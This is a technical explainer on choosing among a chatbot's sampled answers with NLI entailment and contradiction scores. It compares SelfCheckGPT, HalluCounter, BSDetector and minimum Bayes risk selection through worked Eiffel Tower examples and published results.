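- **Different years.** The answers gave five different founding years for a French league. SelfCheckGPT's NLI score was 0.99, close to total contradiction, and HaloCheck's was −0.91. Both were right. A version of SelfCheckGPT based on BERTScore, which measures how similar the words in two texts are in meaning, scored 0.0004, or almost complete agreement, because only the year changed.
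- **Compatible dates.** Four answers said that the 1958 NBA Finals took place on 1–13 April, three of them as a bare date. The fifth said only that they were in April and named the winner. Nothing conflicts, yet SelfCheckGPT's NLI score was 0.87. HaloCheck's was 0.73, which indicates agreement.
- **Conflicting details.** All five answers correctly named the two teams in the 1972 Finals, which was all the question asked for, but they disagreed about the number of games and other details. SelfCheckGPT's NLI score was again 0.99. HaloCheck's was 0.11.

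NLI models can detect that two years differ, but their scores become less reliable when answers give dates in different forms or levels of detail. The 1972 example also shows that a program can give a correct answer a lower score because of details the user didn't ask for.

Elaraby and colleagues chose these examples to show HaloCheck's advantages, but it also did better in a broader comparison. They had people rate 500 sets of five answers for consistency and factual accuracy. HaloCheck's scores correlated with the consistency ratings at 0.82, compared with 0.73 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version. For factual accuracy, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.61. All the answers were about basketball and came from versions of one small model, BLOOM 7B.

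### NLI against simpler measures

NLI does not always do better than counting shared words. Chen and Mueller tested several similarity measures in BSDetector for how well each helped it separate right greedy answers from wrong ones. Word overlap is the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic problems. The figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

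| Test set | Word overlap | Embeddings | Non-contradiction | Non-contradiction with exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.727 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.817 |

Non-contradiction alone beat word overlap only on TriviaQA, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. On CommonsenseQA, the model chooses from a fixed list of options, so matching the words is a good test of whether two answers are the same. Adding the exact-match term helped on all four datasets, most of all on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. Its weight of 0.2 was probably too low for CommonsenseQA, since word overlap alone did much better there. These figures measure how well the scores detect hallucinations, rather than how well they select the best answer.

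NLI does better than BERTScore on longer texts. Manakul and colleagues compared several versions of SelfCheckGPT by how closely their scores for whole passages matched human ratings of accuracy. The correlation was 0.74 for the NLI version and 0.58 for BERTScore. A method that looks for words rarely found in the other samples, which needs very little computation, reached 0.65. On the harder task of finding seriously inaccurate sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, BERTScore and NLI performed almost equally, scoring 46.0 and 45.2, where random guessing scores 29.7.

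### A language model as the judge

A large language model can also judge whether one answer supports another. In SelfCheckGPT's tests, ChatGPT's judgments correlated slightly better with human ratings than NLI scores did (0.78 versus 0.74), and ChatGPT scored well above NLI at finding seriously inaccurate sentences (53.2 versus 45.2). Manakul and colleagues still considered NLI more practical because ChatGPT needed much more computation. Weaker language models of the time could not do the task effectively.

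When they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.79 for NLI and 0.86 for the judge. NLI fell further behind the judge when both used this reliable text, so its errors do not come only from poor samples.

Newer and smaller models are better judges than those early ones, at least for short answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters as judges of whether two answers match. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, and the smaller model mostly erred by rejecting unusual rewordings. Using a smaller judge reduces computation, though each comparison still takes more than it would with a typical NLI model.

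Language models are much better at comparing two texts than at judging on their own whether an answer is true. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark short answers against reference answers. It agreed with one human annotator 98.8% of the time and with another 96.2%, while the annotators agreed with each other 97.5% of the time. When Chen and Mueller gave GPT-4 only a TriviaQA question and an answer, it correctly judged whether the answer was right 83.7% of the time. Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, likewise found GPT models unreliable at verifying answers to difficult science questions.

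The wording of the judge's instructions therefore matters. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) asks its judge only whether an answer matches a reference, not whether the answer is true. A selector can likewise ask its judge only how two candidates compare, and can offer "neutral" as a possible verdict. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced every premise with an unrelated mathematical statement, and four language models correctly labelled almost all the pairs neutral.

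Recent comparisons have not found one best scorer. *HalluScan* tested NLI and a language-model judge on answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The judge gave nearly the same score to every answer. On one set of 50 questions, NLI had an AUROC of 0.773 with one model's answers and 0.333, worse than chance, with another's. These figures are weak evidence about either method because about 93% of the answers were wrong, leaving an average of only three or four right answers per model. *HalluScan* also used NLI to compare claims with retrieved evidence instead of with other answers.

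Chauhan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on nine datasets. Their scores for short answers included exact match, non-contradiction, BERTScore, embedding similarity and the model's judgement of its own answer. No single score was best on every test. They trained classifiers to combine the scores, and the best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 tests, sometimes with as few as 100 labelled answers. The gains were often small. For code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Combinations that used only the text of the answers did nearly as well as those that also used token probabilities. Without labelled answers from the field in which it is used, a program has to fix the weights in advance, as BSDetector does.

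## Choosing by least contradiction or by most entailment

Once every candidate has its scores, the selector can choose the answer that the others contradict least or the one that they entail most. The two rules can pick different answers when some candidates are neutral towards the rest, and both can select a vague answer over a precise and correct one.

### The two rules

Both rules use the averages described earlier, with each of the other answers as a premise and candidate *i* as the hypothesis. Eᵢ is the average probability of entailment, and Cᵢ is the average probability of contradiction.

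The least-contradiction rule picks the candidate with the lowest Cᵢ, and the most-entailment rule picks the one with the highest Eᵢ. The HalluCounter system of Urlana and colleagues switches between the two rules.

*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses a version of SelfCheckGPT that scores an answer by its most contradicted sentence instead of the average over its sentences. Choosing between answers by this score would probably favour short ones, because a long answer has more sentences that might score badly.

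The three NLI probabilities for a pair add up to 1, so the averages do too:

Eᵢ = 1 − Cᵢ − Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the average neutral score. If no pair were neutral, the two rules would always make the same choice. Otherwise, the most-entailment rule counts neutrality against a candidate as heavily as contradiction, and the least-contradiction rule ignores it.

### How a vague answer can win

Suppose a user asks in what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the chatbot gives four answers:

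- **A:** "1889"
- **B:** "1889, for the World's Fair"
- **C:** "1887"
- **D:** "in the late nineteenth century"

The tower opened in 1889, so only C is false. For simplicity, suppose an ideal NLI model reads each answer with the question and gives the right label a probability of 1. C contradicts A and B, and they contradict C. B entails A, but A does not entail B because A doesn't mention the fair. A, B and C all entail D, while D is neutral towards the other three because it does not specify the year.

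| Answer | Average contradiction | Entailment received from the others | Entailment given to the others | Average of both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1889" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B: "1889, for the World's Fair" | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| C: "1887" | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| D: "in the late nineteenth century" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both rules choose D, which is true but does not give the year. Even the false answer, C, supports D, since 1887 was also in the late nineteenth century. No other answer mentions the fair, so B receives no entailment, the same as C.

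Reversing the direction, so that each candidate is the premise, makes B the winner. B happens to be the most informative correct answer, but "1889, for the Olympic Games" would also have scored 2/3, because it too entails A and D. The Games appear in none of the other answers. Scoring a candidate by how many of the others it entails therefore rewards detail, whether or not the detail is true. Averaging the scores from the two directions makes D the winner again.

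The two rules pick the same answer in this example, but they would differ if "in the spring" replaced D. That answer is neutral towards all the others, so its contradiction score is 0 and the least-contradiction rule picks it. Its entailment score is also 0, so the most-entailment rule picks A, which B still entails. Subtracting contradiction from entailment does not decide between A and "in the spring", because both then score 0.

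Drawing more answers helps only if the program also averages entailment in both directions. Suppose that eight of ten answers are "1889", one is "1887" and one is "in the late nineteenth century". The vague answer has the lowest contradiction score (0, against 1/9 for each "1889") and the highest score for being entailed by the others (1, against 7/9). Averaging both directions gives each "1889" a score of 5/6 and the vague answer 1/2. When one vague answer competes with specific ones that all entail it, a repeated specific answer outscores the vague one on this average only if it makes up more than half of the candidates.

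Sometimes a vague answer is the best one to show. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) accepts both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" as correct answers to when Barack Obama was born, and scores accuracy separately from informativeness. Its method combines sampled answers into one whose level of detail suits the model's uncertainty. Under this scoring, accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points higher on average than with standard methods, which tended to produce specific but wrong answers. If ten samples gave ten different days in 1961, "1961" would be a sensible reply. But if eight of ten samples agreed on 1889, answering "in the late nineteenth century" would discard information the model had, and a test that measures only truthfulness would not detect the loss.

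Real NLI scores are noisier than those in the table. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that an NLI model wrongly flagged correct answers that were only a name or a number, such as "two", because they contained too little text to confirm entailment. The same model accepted fluent fabrications such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". A bare "1889" might therefore score lower than it should. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) adds some context by putting the question in front of each answer for the NLI comparison, which is simpler than rewriting each answer as a statement.

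### The general form: minimum Bayes risk selection

Both rules are forms of minimum Bayes risk selection. The "risk" of an answer is its expected loss, meaning how much it is likely to differ from another answer drawn from the same model. The lowest risk is the same thing as the highest expected similarity. Bertsch and colleagues estimate it for a candidate *y′* as

(sum of G(y, y′) over the sampled answers y) / (number of sampled answers)

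where *G* can be any function that scores one text against another. Setting *G* to the entailment score gives the most-entailment rule, and setting it to 1 minus the contradiction score gives the least-contradiction rule. The sum may include the comparison of a candidate with itself, which usually adds about the same amount to every score.

If *G* counts only exact matches, the rule is a majority vote. In the first Eiffel Tower example, a program that extracted the year from each answer and counted votes would choose 1889 by two votes to one. The vague answer names no year, so it would get no vote from the others. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) note in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* that the winner's risk under exact matching is 1 minus its share of the answers, so a winner with seven votes out of ten has a risk of 0.3.

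That figure estimates how well an answer matches the model's outputs, not a 30% chance that the answer is wrong. More samples only make the estimate more precise. If a model answers "1887" 70% of the time, a thousand samples will confirm that "1887" is its most typical answer, even though the tower opened in 1889.

Tomov and colleagues distinguish the model's distribution of answers from the unknown true distribution. They show that, when risk is measured against the model's distribution and a question has one right answer, the lowest risk of any answer is never higher than the right answer's risk. If that lowest risk is high, the right answer must also be unlike most of the model's answers. A low risk permits no similar conclusion, because the model may be repeating an error.

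Improving the similarity measure can't remove this limit, but adding information from another source might. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) weights each sample by a score from a reward model, a separate model trained to judge the quality of answers. The average then depends on the reward model's scores as well as on how often the chatbot gives each answer. If the reward model gave no weight to any wrong sample, the rule would choose the right answer given enough samples. Real reward models make mistakes, so the result depends on their accuracy.

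#### Biases from the similarity measure

A selector also inherits the weaknesses of its similarity measure. Bertsch and colleagues cite machine translation work in which selection with BLEU, which measures matching word sequences, favoured short sentences. Selection with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, produced more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them. Entailment scores are similarly biased towards vague answers.

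One remedy, which some systems already use, is to choose the displayed answer from one set and compare it with the answers in another. Bertsch and colleagues call these the hypothesis set and the evidence set. The evidence should represent everything the model might say, while the hypotheses need only be good answers. In the Eiffel Tower example, the program could use all four answers as evidence but show only one that names a year. A would then be the most entailed, and A and B would tie as the least contradicted.

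The choice of hypotheses can matter more than the similarity measure. Bertsch and colleagues summarised news articles using hypotheses sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and evidence from ordinary samples. Selection with BEER, another translation measure, scored 46.3 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 43.2 for beam search. An earlier study with the same model and articles had found that BEER selection did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think the results differed because the earlier study's hypotheses included all the evidence samples.

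Averaging can also favour compromises. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps disconnecting. The prompt tells the chatbot to reply with either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of the six candidates, two list steps, three are emails and one mixes the two. Standard selection picks the mixture because it is fairly similar to all the other candidates, even though it breaks the instruction.

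Eikema and colleagues then built 3,000 sets of candidates that differed in structure, such as lists and paragraphs, or in tone or purpose. The selected answer was also the one the rule would have picked from answers of its own type in only 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, a trained similarity measure. They address this by making the similarity measure account for whether two answers are of the same type. Exact matching avoids compromise answers, since being slightly similar to many others adds nothing to an answer's score.

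### Tests of the two rules

Lin, Trivedi and Sun tested entailment and non-contradiction on the same sampled answers. They drew 20 answers to each question, averaged the scores over both directions, and measured how well each candidate's average score separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the results as AUROC scores for three datasets. CoQA has questions about a given passage, while TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions rely on the model's own knowledge.

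| Model | TriviaQA: non-contradiction / entailment | CoQA: non-contradiction / entailment | Natural Questions: non-contradiction / entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 0.896 / 0.928 | 0.824 / 0.841 | 0.718 / 0.835 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.937 / 0.946 | 0.845 / 0.849 | 0.734 / 0.840 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.900 / 0.894 | 0.774 / 0.768 | 0.763 / 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.706 / 0.694 | 0.693 / 0.678 |

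Choosing the most entailed answer did better than choosing the least contradicted one in seven of the twelve tests. Its largest leads were on Natural Questions for OPT and LLaMA, which answered only 9% and 24% of those questions correctly. For GPT-3.5, choosing the least contradicted answer was slightly better on all three datasets.

Lin and colleagues suggest that entailment helps because poor answers can be meaningless without contradicting each other. When they asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, its answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". A contradiction score treats these as compatible. The model also gave ten different names for the lead singer of the Stylistics, and both kinds of score showed that disagreement.

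Entailment therefore seems the safer choice for open questions and for models that often give off-topic answers. The choice matters much less for a stronger model answering short factual questions. But these tests compared answers across many questions, so they measure how well each method detects hallucinations, not how well it selects among several answers to the same question.

#### A passage instead of other answers

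*Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (Fortier-Dubois and Rosati, 2022) tested the two scores on 16 datasets, nine of them multiple-choice. In each case the system had a passage to consult. A question-answering model gave each possible answer a confidence score, and a second model turned the question and answer into a statement. An NLI model then assessed the statement with the passage as the premise.

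They used the scores in two ways. The first was to choose among the options for every question. The second was to filter answers the question-answering model had already chosen, keeping only the best 50% or 20%. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the multiple-choice sets, using the largest NLI model.

| Score | Choosing an option, all questions | Keeping the best 50% | Keeping the best 20% |
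|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction alone | 76.58 | 92.13 | 94.79 |
| Entailment alone | 74.50 | 91.24 | 93.50 |
| Confidence alone | 84.08 | 94.52 | 97.45 |
| Confidence and contradiction | 84.33 | 94.74 | 97.57 |
| Confidence and entailment | 84.31 | 93.43 | 95.40 |
| All three | 84.57 | 93.90 | 95.43 |

Choosing by least contradiction was more accurate than choosing by most entailment in all three columns, but choosing by confidence alone was far more accurate than either. Combining all three scores raised accuracy in choosing among options only from 84.08% to 84.57%. The formula for combining them came from just 100 examples in one dataset, which may explain why adding entailment to confidence lowered accuracy in the other two columns.

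The advantage of contradiction over entailment depends heavily on one dataset, CosmosQA, which tests common-sense inference from a passage. When choosing among its options, the least-contradiction rule was right 59.3% of the time and the most-entailment rule 36.2%. On the other eight datasets, entailment is slightly more accurate, at 79.3% against 78.7%, or 96.6% against 96.2% when only the best-scoring 20% of answers are kept. CosmosQA answers often go beyond what the passage states, so the passage may neither entail nor contradict a correct answer. On CosmosQA, entailment scores had almost no correlation with correctness (0.05), compared with −0.34 for contradiction scores.

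The result also depends on the NLI model. With two smaller models, entailment was better than contradiction for choosing among options, by 63.2% to 61.6% with one and 67.1% to 64.2% with the other. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati are cautious about their findings and do not call contradiction a better strategy.

On the other seven datasets, the system had to copy an answer from the passage. F1 on the top 20% of answers was 68.3 when they were ranked by contradiction, 67.6 by entailment and 72.8 by confidence. Adding entailment to confidence raised F1 to 75.0, the best result. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati did not test choosing among answers here, because the system's top four were usually almost the same phrase.

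Their results apply only indirectly to sampled answers, because a passage is evidence from outside the model.

### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

A selector returns one of the candidates unchanged, so it adds no new claims but cannot combine the correct parts of several flawed candidates.

Universal self-consistency also returns one of the existing answers, but it doesn't use pairwise scores. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, instead put all the candidates into one prompt and ask a language model to pick the most consistent. This can work even when no two answers match. In one example each answer is a list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

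With eight candidates, the model's choice on mathematics problems nearly always did about as well as a majority vote, but with 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble counting and reading such a long prompt. When they asked for the most detailed candidate instead of the most consistent, the summaries chosen for two sets of long documents overlapped more with those written by people. This instruction could counter the preference for vague answers, but it could also reward invented detail.

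Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, choose one sentence at a time. Their program samples five versions of the next sentence, keeps the one whose words appear most often in the others, and continues from there. Every sentence comes from a sample, but the complete text may be new. Sampling each sentence after fixing the previous ones reduced unsupported sentences in news summaries. Human judges found 4.6% of sentences unsupported with this method, compared with 12.1% when Malon and Zhu picked sentences from complete summaries written separately.

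When answers are lists, a program can merge samples without asking a model to write anything. Tomov and colleagues include every item that appears in at least half of the samples. Suppose a chatbot says that Canada borders the Atlantic and Pacific, then the Pacific and Arctic, then the Atlantic and Arctic. Each ocean appears in two of the three answers, so the merged list contains all three and is correct. No selector could have returned this list, because none of the samples was complete. The same method would also include a false item that appeared in at least half of the samples.

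Merging free-text answers usually requires a language model. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, had a model read three of its own answers and write a fourth. They compared this with having the model choose one of the three. With Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on eight tests each, merging did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other. The largest difference in accuracy was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where GPT-4o mini scored 85.1% by merging and 80.5% by choosing.

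Majority voting performed much closer to merging. On the five tests where Li, Feng and colleagues could count matching answers, voting among four samples beat merging in three of ten comparisons and tied in one. Choosing may therefore have been weak in their tests because the model was asked to judge its own answers. Li, Feng and colleagues did not test selection by NLI scores.

A merged answer can be right even when every candidate is wrong, so merging could in principle score higher than an oracle that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. In practice, merging scored well below the oracle. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 42.2% by merging, while an oracle choosing among its samples would have scored 56.5%.

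Merging also tends to favour points that the candidates share. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) compared two ways of merging three answers to research questions. The merged answers met 97% to 99% of the marking criteria that all three candidates had met, but only 44% to 51% of those that just one had met. Merging therefore lost some correct and useful material. Selecting the best candidate would have kept all of that candidate's unique points and lost those of the other two.

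A merged answer is new text, so the scores of the original candidates do not apply to it. To measure how well the samples support the merged answer, a program has to compare it with them.

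## Weighting the question against the other answers

The vague answer about the Eiffel Tower won because the selector compared the answers only with one another. Those comparisons did not favour an answer that gave the year, which the user had asked for. Scoring how well each answer fits the question can correct this, but the selector then has to weigh that score against agreement with the other answers. HalluCounter and BSDetector both use fixed weights, and neither paper reports how other weights performed.

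### How HalluCounter chooses an answer

HalluCounter, the system built by Urlana and colleagues, works in five steps.

1. The program asks the chatbot the same question ten times at temperature 1. The prompt requests the answer alone, and the program cuts off each reply after 32 tokens.
2. An NLI model compares the question with each answer, and each answer with the other nine. Once the program has averaged the comparisons between answers, every candidate has six numbers: entailment, neutral and contradiction scores against the question, and the same three against the other answers.
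3. A trained classifier uses these numbers to label each candidate accurate or hallucinated.
4. The program counts the labels. If at least half of them are "hallucinated", that is the overall verdict. Otherwise the verdict is "accurate".
5. The program picks one answer, using a different formula for each verdict.

If the verdict is "hallucinated", it picks the candidate with the lowest value of

0.3 × question contradiction + 0.7 × average contradiction

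and if the verdict is "accurate", it picks the one with the highest value of

0.3 × question entailment + 0.7 × average entailment

The paper gives two versions of the last step. In the text, the program chooses only among the candidates whose label matches the overall verdict, but the printed equation covers all the candidates. If the classifier labels six answers hallucinated and four accurate, the text's version gives the user one of the six, while the equation's version could still choose one of the four. Neither version limits the choice to the four that passed, which would be the obvious approach. The two versions give the same result when all ten answers get the same label.

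Urlana and colleagues write that they chose weights of 0.3 and 0.7 after experimenting with various combinations. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives results for any other pair, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of answer depends on the weights.

They built two kinds of classifier. One is statistical and combines several decision-tree methods. The other is a version of BERT, a small language model, which takes as input the six numbers written out in a sentence and can also take the question and the answer. The training data came from six open models, which gave ten answers to each of 24,665 clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and 50,695 questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

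HalluCounter also gives a confidence score, the share of labels that match the overall verdict. If seven of ten answers are labelled "hallucinated", the confidence is 70%. The score measures how much the labels agree with each other, and ten copies of one wrong answer would probably all get the same label. For Llama 3 70B's answers to the *Jeopardy!* clues, the average confidence was 100%, although the best classifier for that test set had an AUROC of only 0.78.

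### What a question can entail

Entailment is a relation between statements, and a question states very little, though it does take some things for granted, called presuppositions. "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" presupposes that the tower opened in a particular year. It doesn't specify the year, so it neither entails "1889" nor contradicts "1887", and a careful reader would label the question neutral when paired with either answer. The question entails only useless answers, such as "It opened in some year".

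An NLI model returns three scores for any two texts, even a question and an answer. Urlana and colleagues use these scores to judge whether an answer is relevant to the question, which is about all the scores can measure. If a question asks for a year, an answer that gives one should score better than "It's in Paris", but the scores don't show which year is right.

Contradiction with the question is a more troublesome signal, because it mostly picks out answers that reject a presupposition. If a user asks when the Eiffel Tower moved to London, the best answer, that it never moved, contradicts the question. Likewise, in the earlier example of the user who thinks Google was founded in 2001, the correct answer, "1998", contradicts the user's text. A selector that penalises contradiction with the question will favour answers that go along with the user's mistake.

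For ordinary questions, this contradiction score should be close to 0 for every candidate, so with a weight of 0.3 it will hardly affect the ranking. HalluCounter relies on contradiction when it has classified most of the answers as wrong, so the question may contribute least when the other answers are least reliable. In the Eiffel Tower example, with question scores near 0, HalluCounter's contradiction formula would still pick the vague answer.

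Some questions contain more factual claims than others. *Jeopardy!* clues, for example, often describe the answer with indirect hints. The invented clue "This iron tower opened in Paris in 1889" contains several claims that fit the Eiffel Tower but not Big Ben. A model with some knowledge of both could use the clue as evidence.

Urlana and colleagues cite Fortier-Dubois and Rosati's work on contradiction in question answering to support the use of question scores. But that work used an informative passage as the premise, so its results are weak support for using a question alone.

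### How the weight changes the choice

Suppose an NLI model scores how well the question fits each of the four Eiffel Tower answers, giving A 0.6, B 0.8, C 0.6 and D 0.1. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the answers with a year would fit better than the one without, and that the fullest answer would fit best. The table combines these scores with the average entailment scores from both directions, using three different weights for the question and giving the rest of the weight to the other answers.

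| Answer | Fit with the question | Agreement with the others | Question weight 0.1 | Question weight 0.3 | Question weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "1889" | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| B: "1889, for the World's Fair" | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| C: "1887" | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| D: "in the late nineteenth century" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

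At HalluCounter's weights of 0.3 and 0.7, B wins and the user gets the year. At 0.1, the vague answer wins again. The change comes where B and D have equal totals. If *w* is the weight on the question, that is where

0.8w + (1 − w)/3 = 0.1w + (1 − w)/2

which gives a *w* of about 0.19. Small changes in the scores can move this point a long way. If the model had given D a question score of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the two would be equal at 0.36, and D would win at HalluCounter's weights.

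A high weight also has a drawback. Above 0.4, the false answer C ranks higher than D, which is vague but true. The question score is 0.6 for both A (1889) and C (1887), so the whole gap between them comes from the other answers. If most of the samples had given 1887, the question score would not have stopped that answer from winning. The question score also doesn't measure whether details are true. "1889, for the Olympic Games" would probably fit the question as well as B does, and in B's place it would win with the same total.

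The stated weights can also misrepresent how much each kind of evidence matters. The question scores in the table span a range of 0.7, while the agreement scores span only 0.33. After weighting, the question scores can shift the totals by up to 0.21 and the agreement scores by up to 0.23, so the 30 to 70 split is close to even in practice. If the NLI model labelled nearly every question-answer pair neutral, the same weights would give the question almost no influence.

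Urlana and colleagues describe the NLI model's outputs as logits, which are raw scores, and ranking by these can give a different result from ranking by probabilities. Suppose one pair has raw scores of 4 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3.9 for contradiction, and another has 3, 0 and −3. The first pair has the higher raw entailment score, but its entailment probability is only 52%, compared with 95% for the second. A program that mixes scores should convert them to the same scale first.

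Work on translation suggests that good weights depend on the scoring method. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested weights in a rule that chooses among 256 candidate translations. They split the usual average similarity into four parts, including one for each direction of comparison, and tried nine weights for each part. Increasing the weight on one of the directions steadily worsened results when BLEU was the similarity measure, but usually improved them, up to a point, with BERTScore. These patterns depended mainly on the similarity measure and were broadly the same across 12 translation tests. They did not weigh candidates against a question, but their results are a good reason not to reuse the weights 0.3 and 0.7 with a different NLI model.

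### What the question scores added in tests

Urlana and colleagues trained their statistical classifier on the question scores alone, on the scores between answers alone, and on both. The table shows the AUROC on the two human-labelled test sets, with the Kaggle set also broken down by source.

| Test set | Question only | Other answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, average of the four sources | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
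| General knowledge | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics (MathQSA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

On the Kaggle questions, the question scores alone were no better than chance. They did better on *Jeopardy!*, as expected if the clues contain more information. Even there, adding them to the scores between answers raised the AUROC by only 0.01.

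The average gain on Kaggle, from 0.66 to 0.70, came almost entirely from mathematics. That gain is fragile, because about 97% of the MathQA answers were wrong and the AUROC depends on the few that were right. On science questions, adding the question scores made detection slightly worse. Counting the tokens and punctuation marks in each answer raised the Kaggle average from 0.70 to 0.74, as much as the question scores had.

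The paper's summary table seems to show the opposite pattern for Llama 3 70B on the Kaggle questions, but it appears to have the question and other-answer columns swapped. It gives the BERT classifier an AUROC of 0.80 with question scores alone and 0.55 with the other answers alone, while the detailed results for the same test average 0.55 for the question and 0.80 for the other answers.

The reversal for this model on *Jeopardy!* does seem to be real. The statistical classifier scored 0.61 with the question alone and 0.54 with the other answers alone. For the BERT classifier, the detailed results average 0.67 and 0.48. HalluCounter labeled the model as hallucinating on only 17% of these clues. Perhaps the model made its remaining mistakes consistently, in which case comparing its answers would catch few of them.

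The BERT classifier that read the question and the answer as well as the six numbers had the highest AUROC on the human-labelled Kaggle set, 0.76. From the text, a classifier can learn that models usually get certain kinds of question wrong. This helps it detect hallucinations, but it doesn't help it choose between the ten answers to a question, because it applies equally to all of them.

The other figures also measure only detection. Urlana and colleagues did not test whether the question scores help rank the answers to a single question.

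### A retrieved passage as the premise

For a program that can look things up, a retrieved passage is a much better premise than the question. The NLI model judges whether the passage entails each answer, rewritten as a statement.

Suppose the program finds this sentence: "Building work on the Eiffel Tower began in 1887, and the tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair." An ideal NLI model would label "The tower opened in 1889" as entailed by the passage and "The tower opened in 1887" as contradicted by it. The program needs to compare full statements here because both years appear in the passage. Given only "1887", the model might label the wrong answer as supported.

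The passage separates true answers from false ones, but not precise answers from vague ones. It entails A, B and D, so each scores 1, while C scores 0. If these scores replace the question scores at a weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.53 for A and B, 0.12 for C and 0.65 for D. D, the vague answer, again scores highest, and would at any weight below 1, because it ties for the best passage score and has the highest agreement.

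Using all three kinds of evidence gives the right answer in this example, B. With equal weights for the question, the passage and the other answers, B scores 0.71, A 0.64, D 0.53 and C 0.26. If B were replaced with "1889, for the Olympic Games", that answer would lose because the passage does not support it. The question score lowers the total for the vague answer, and the passage score does the same for the false ones.

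SelfCheckGPT got better results when a Wikipedia paragraph replaced its samples, which supports giving a passage considerable weight. But the passage has to be correct and about the right subject. If it gives the wrong opening date, the program will favor a false answer that matches the passage.

The chatbot may also have read the passage before answering, as in systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt. Its answers may then agree because they all come from the same text. In that case, agreement between the answers and support from the passage are partly the same evidence, and adding the two scores counts the shared evidence twice.

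### Asking the model for a verdict

BSDetector, the system from Chen and Mueller, also looks at the question and each answer together, but it asks the chatbot whether the answer is right. Its confidence score is

0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × verdict

where consistency is the average similarity to the comparison answers, including the term for exact matches.

The program gets the verdict by prompting the chatbot twice. It first gives the chatbot the question and a proposed answer, and has it explain its reasoning before choosing "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure". It then asks whether the chatbot is really sure and has it choose again. The program counts "correct" as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and averages the two scores. Chen and Mueller avoided ratings from 0 to 100 because the model nearly always gave itself more than 90.

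An NLI model that reads only the question and an answer can judge little more than whether the two fit together. A chatbot judging the same pair can also use what it learned in training and reason through the problem again, so it may recognise that the tower opened in 1889 or find the mistake in a calculation. Chen and Mueller expect the chatbot's verdict to help when a model gives the same nonsensical answer every time, since checking consistency alone would not reveal the problem.

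At a weight of 0.3, though, the verdict can change the choice only when the vote is fairly close. Suppose three of five comparison answers say 1887 and two say 1889, and the chatbot correctly rejects 1887 and accepts 1889. If the similarity scores are ideal, 1887 has a consistency of 0.6 and a total of 0.42, while 1889 has a consistency of 0.4 and a total of 0.58, so the right answer wins. If four of the five say 1887, the totals are 0.56 for 1887 and 0.44 for 1889, so the wrong answer wins despite correct verdicts. Rejecting 1887 still lowers its confidence from a possible 0.86 to 0.56, which might be enough to flag it as doubtful.

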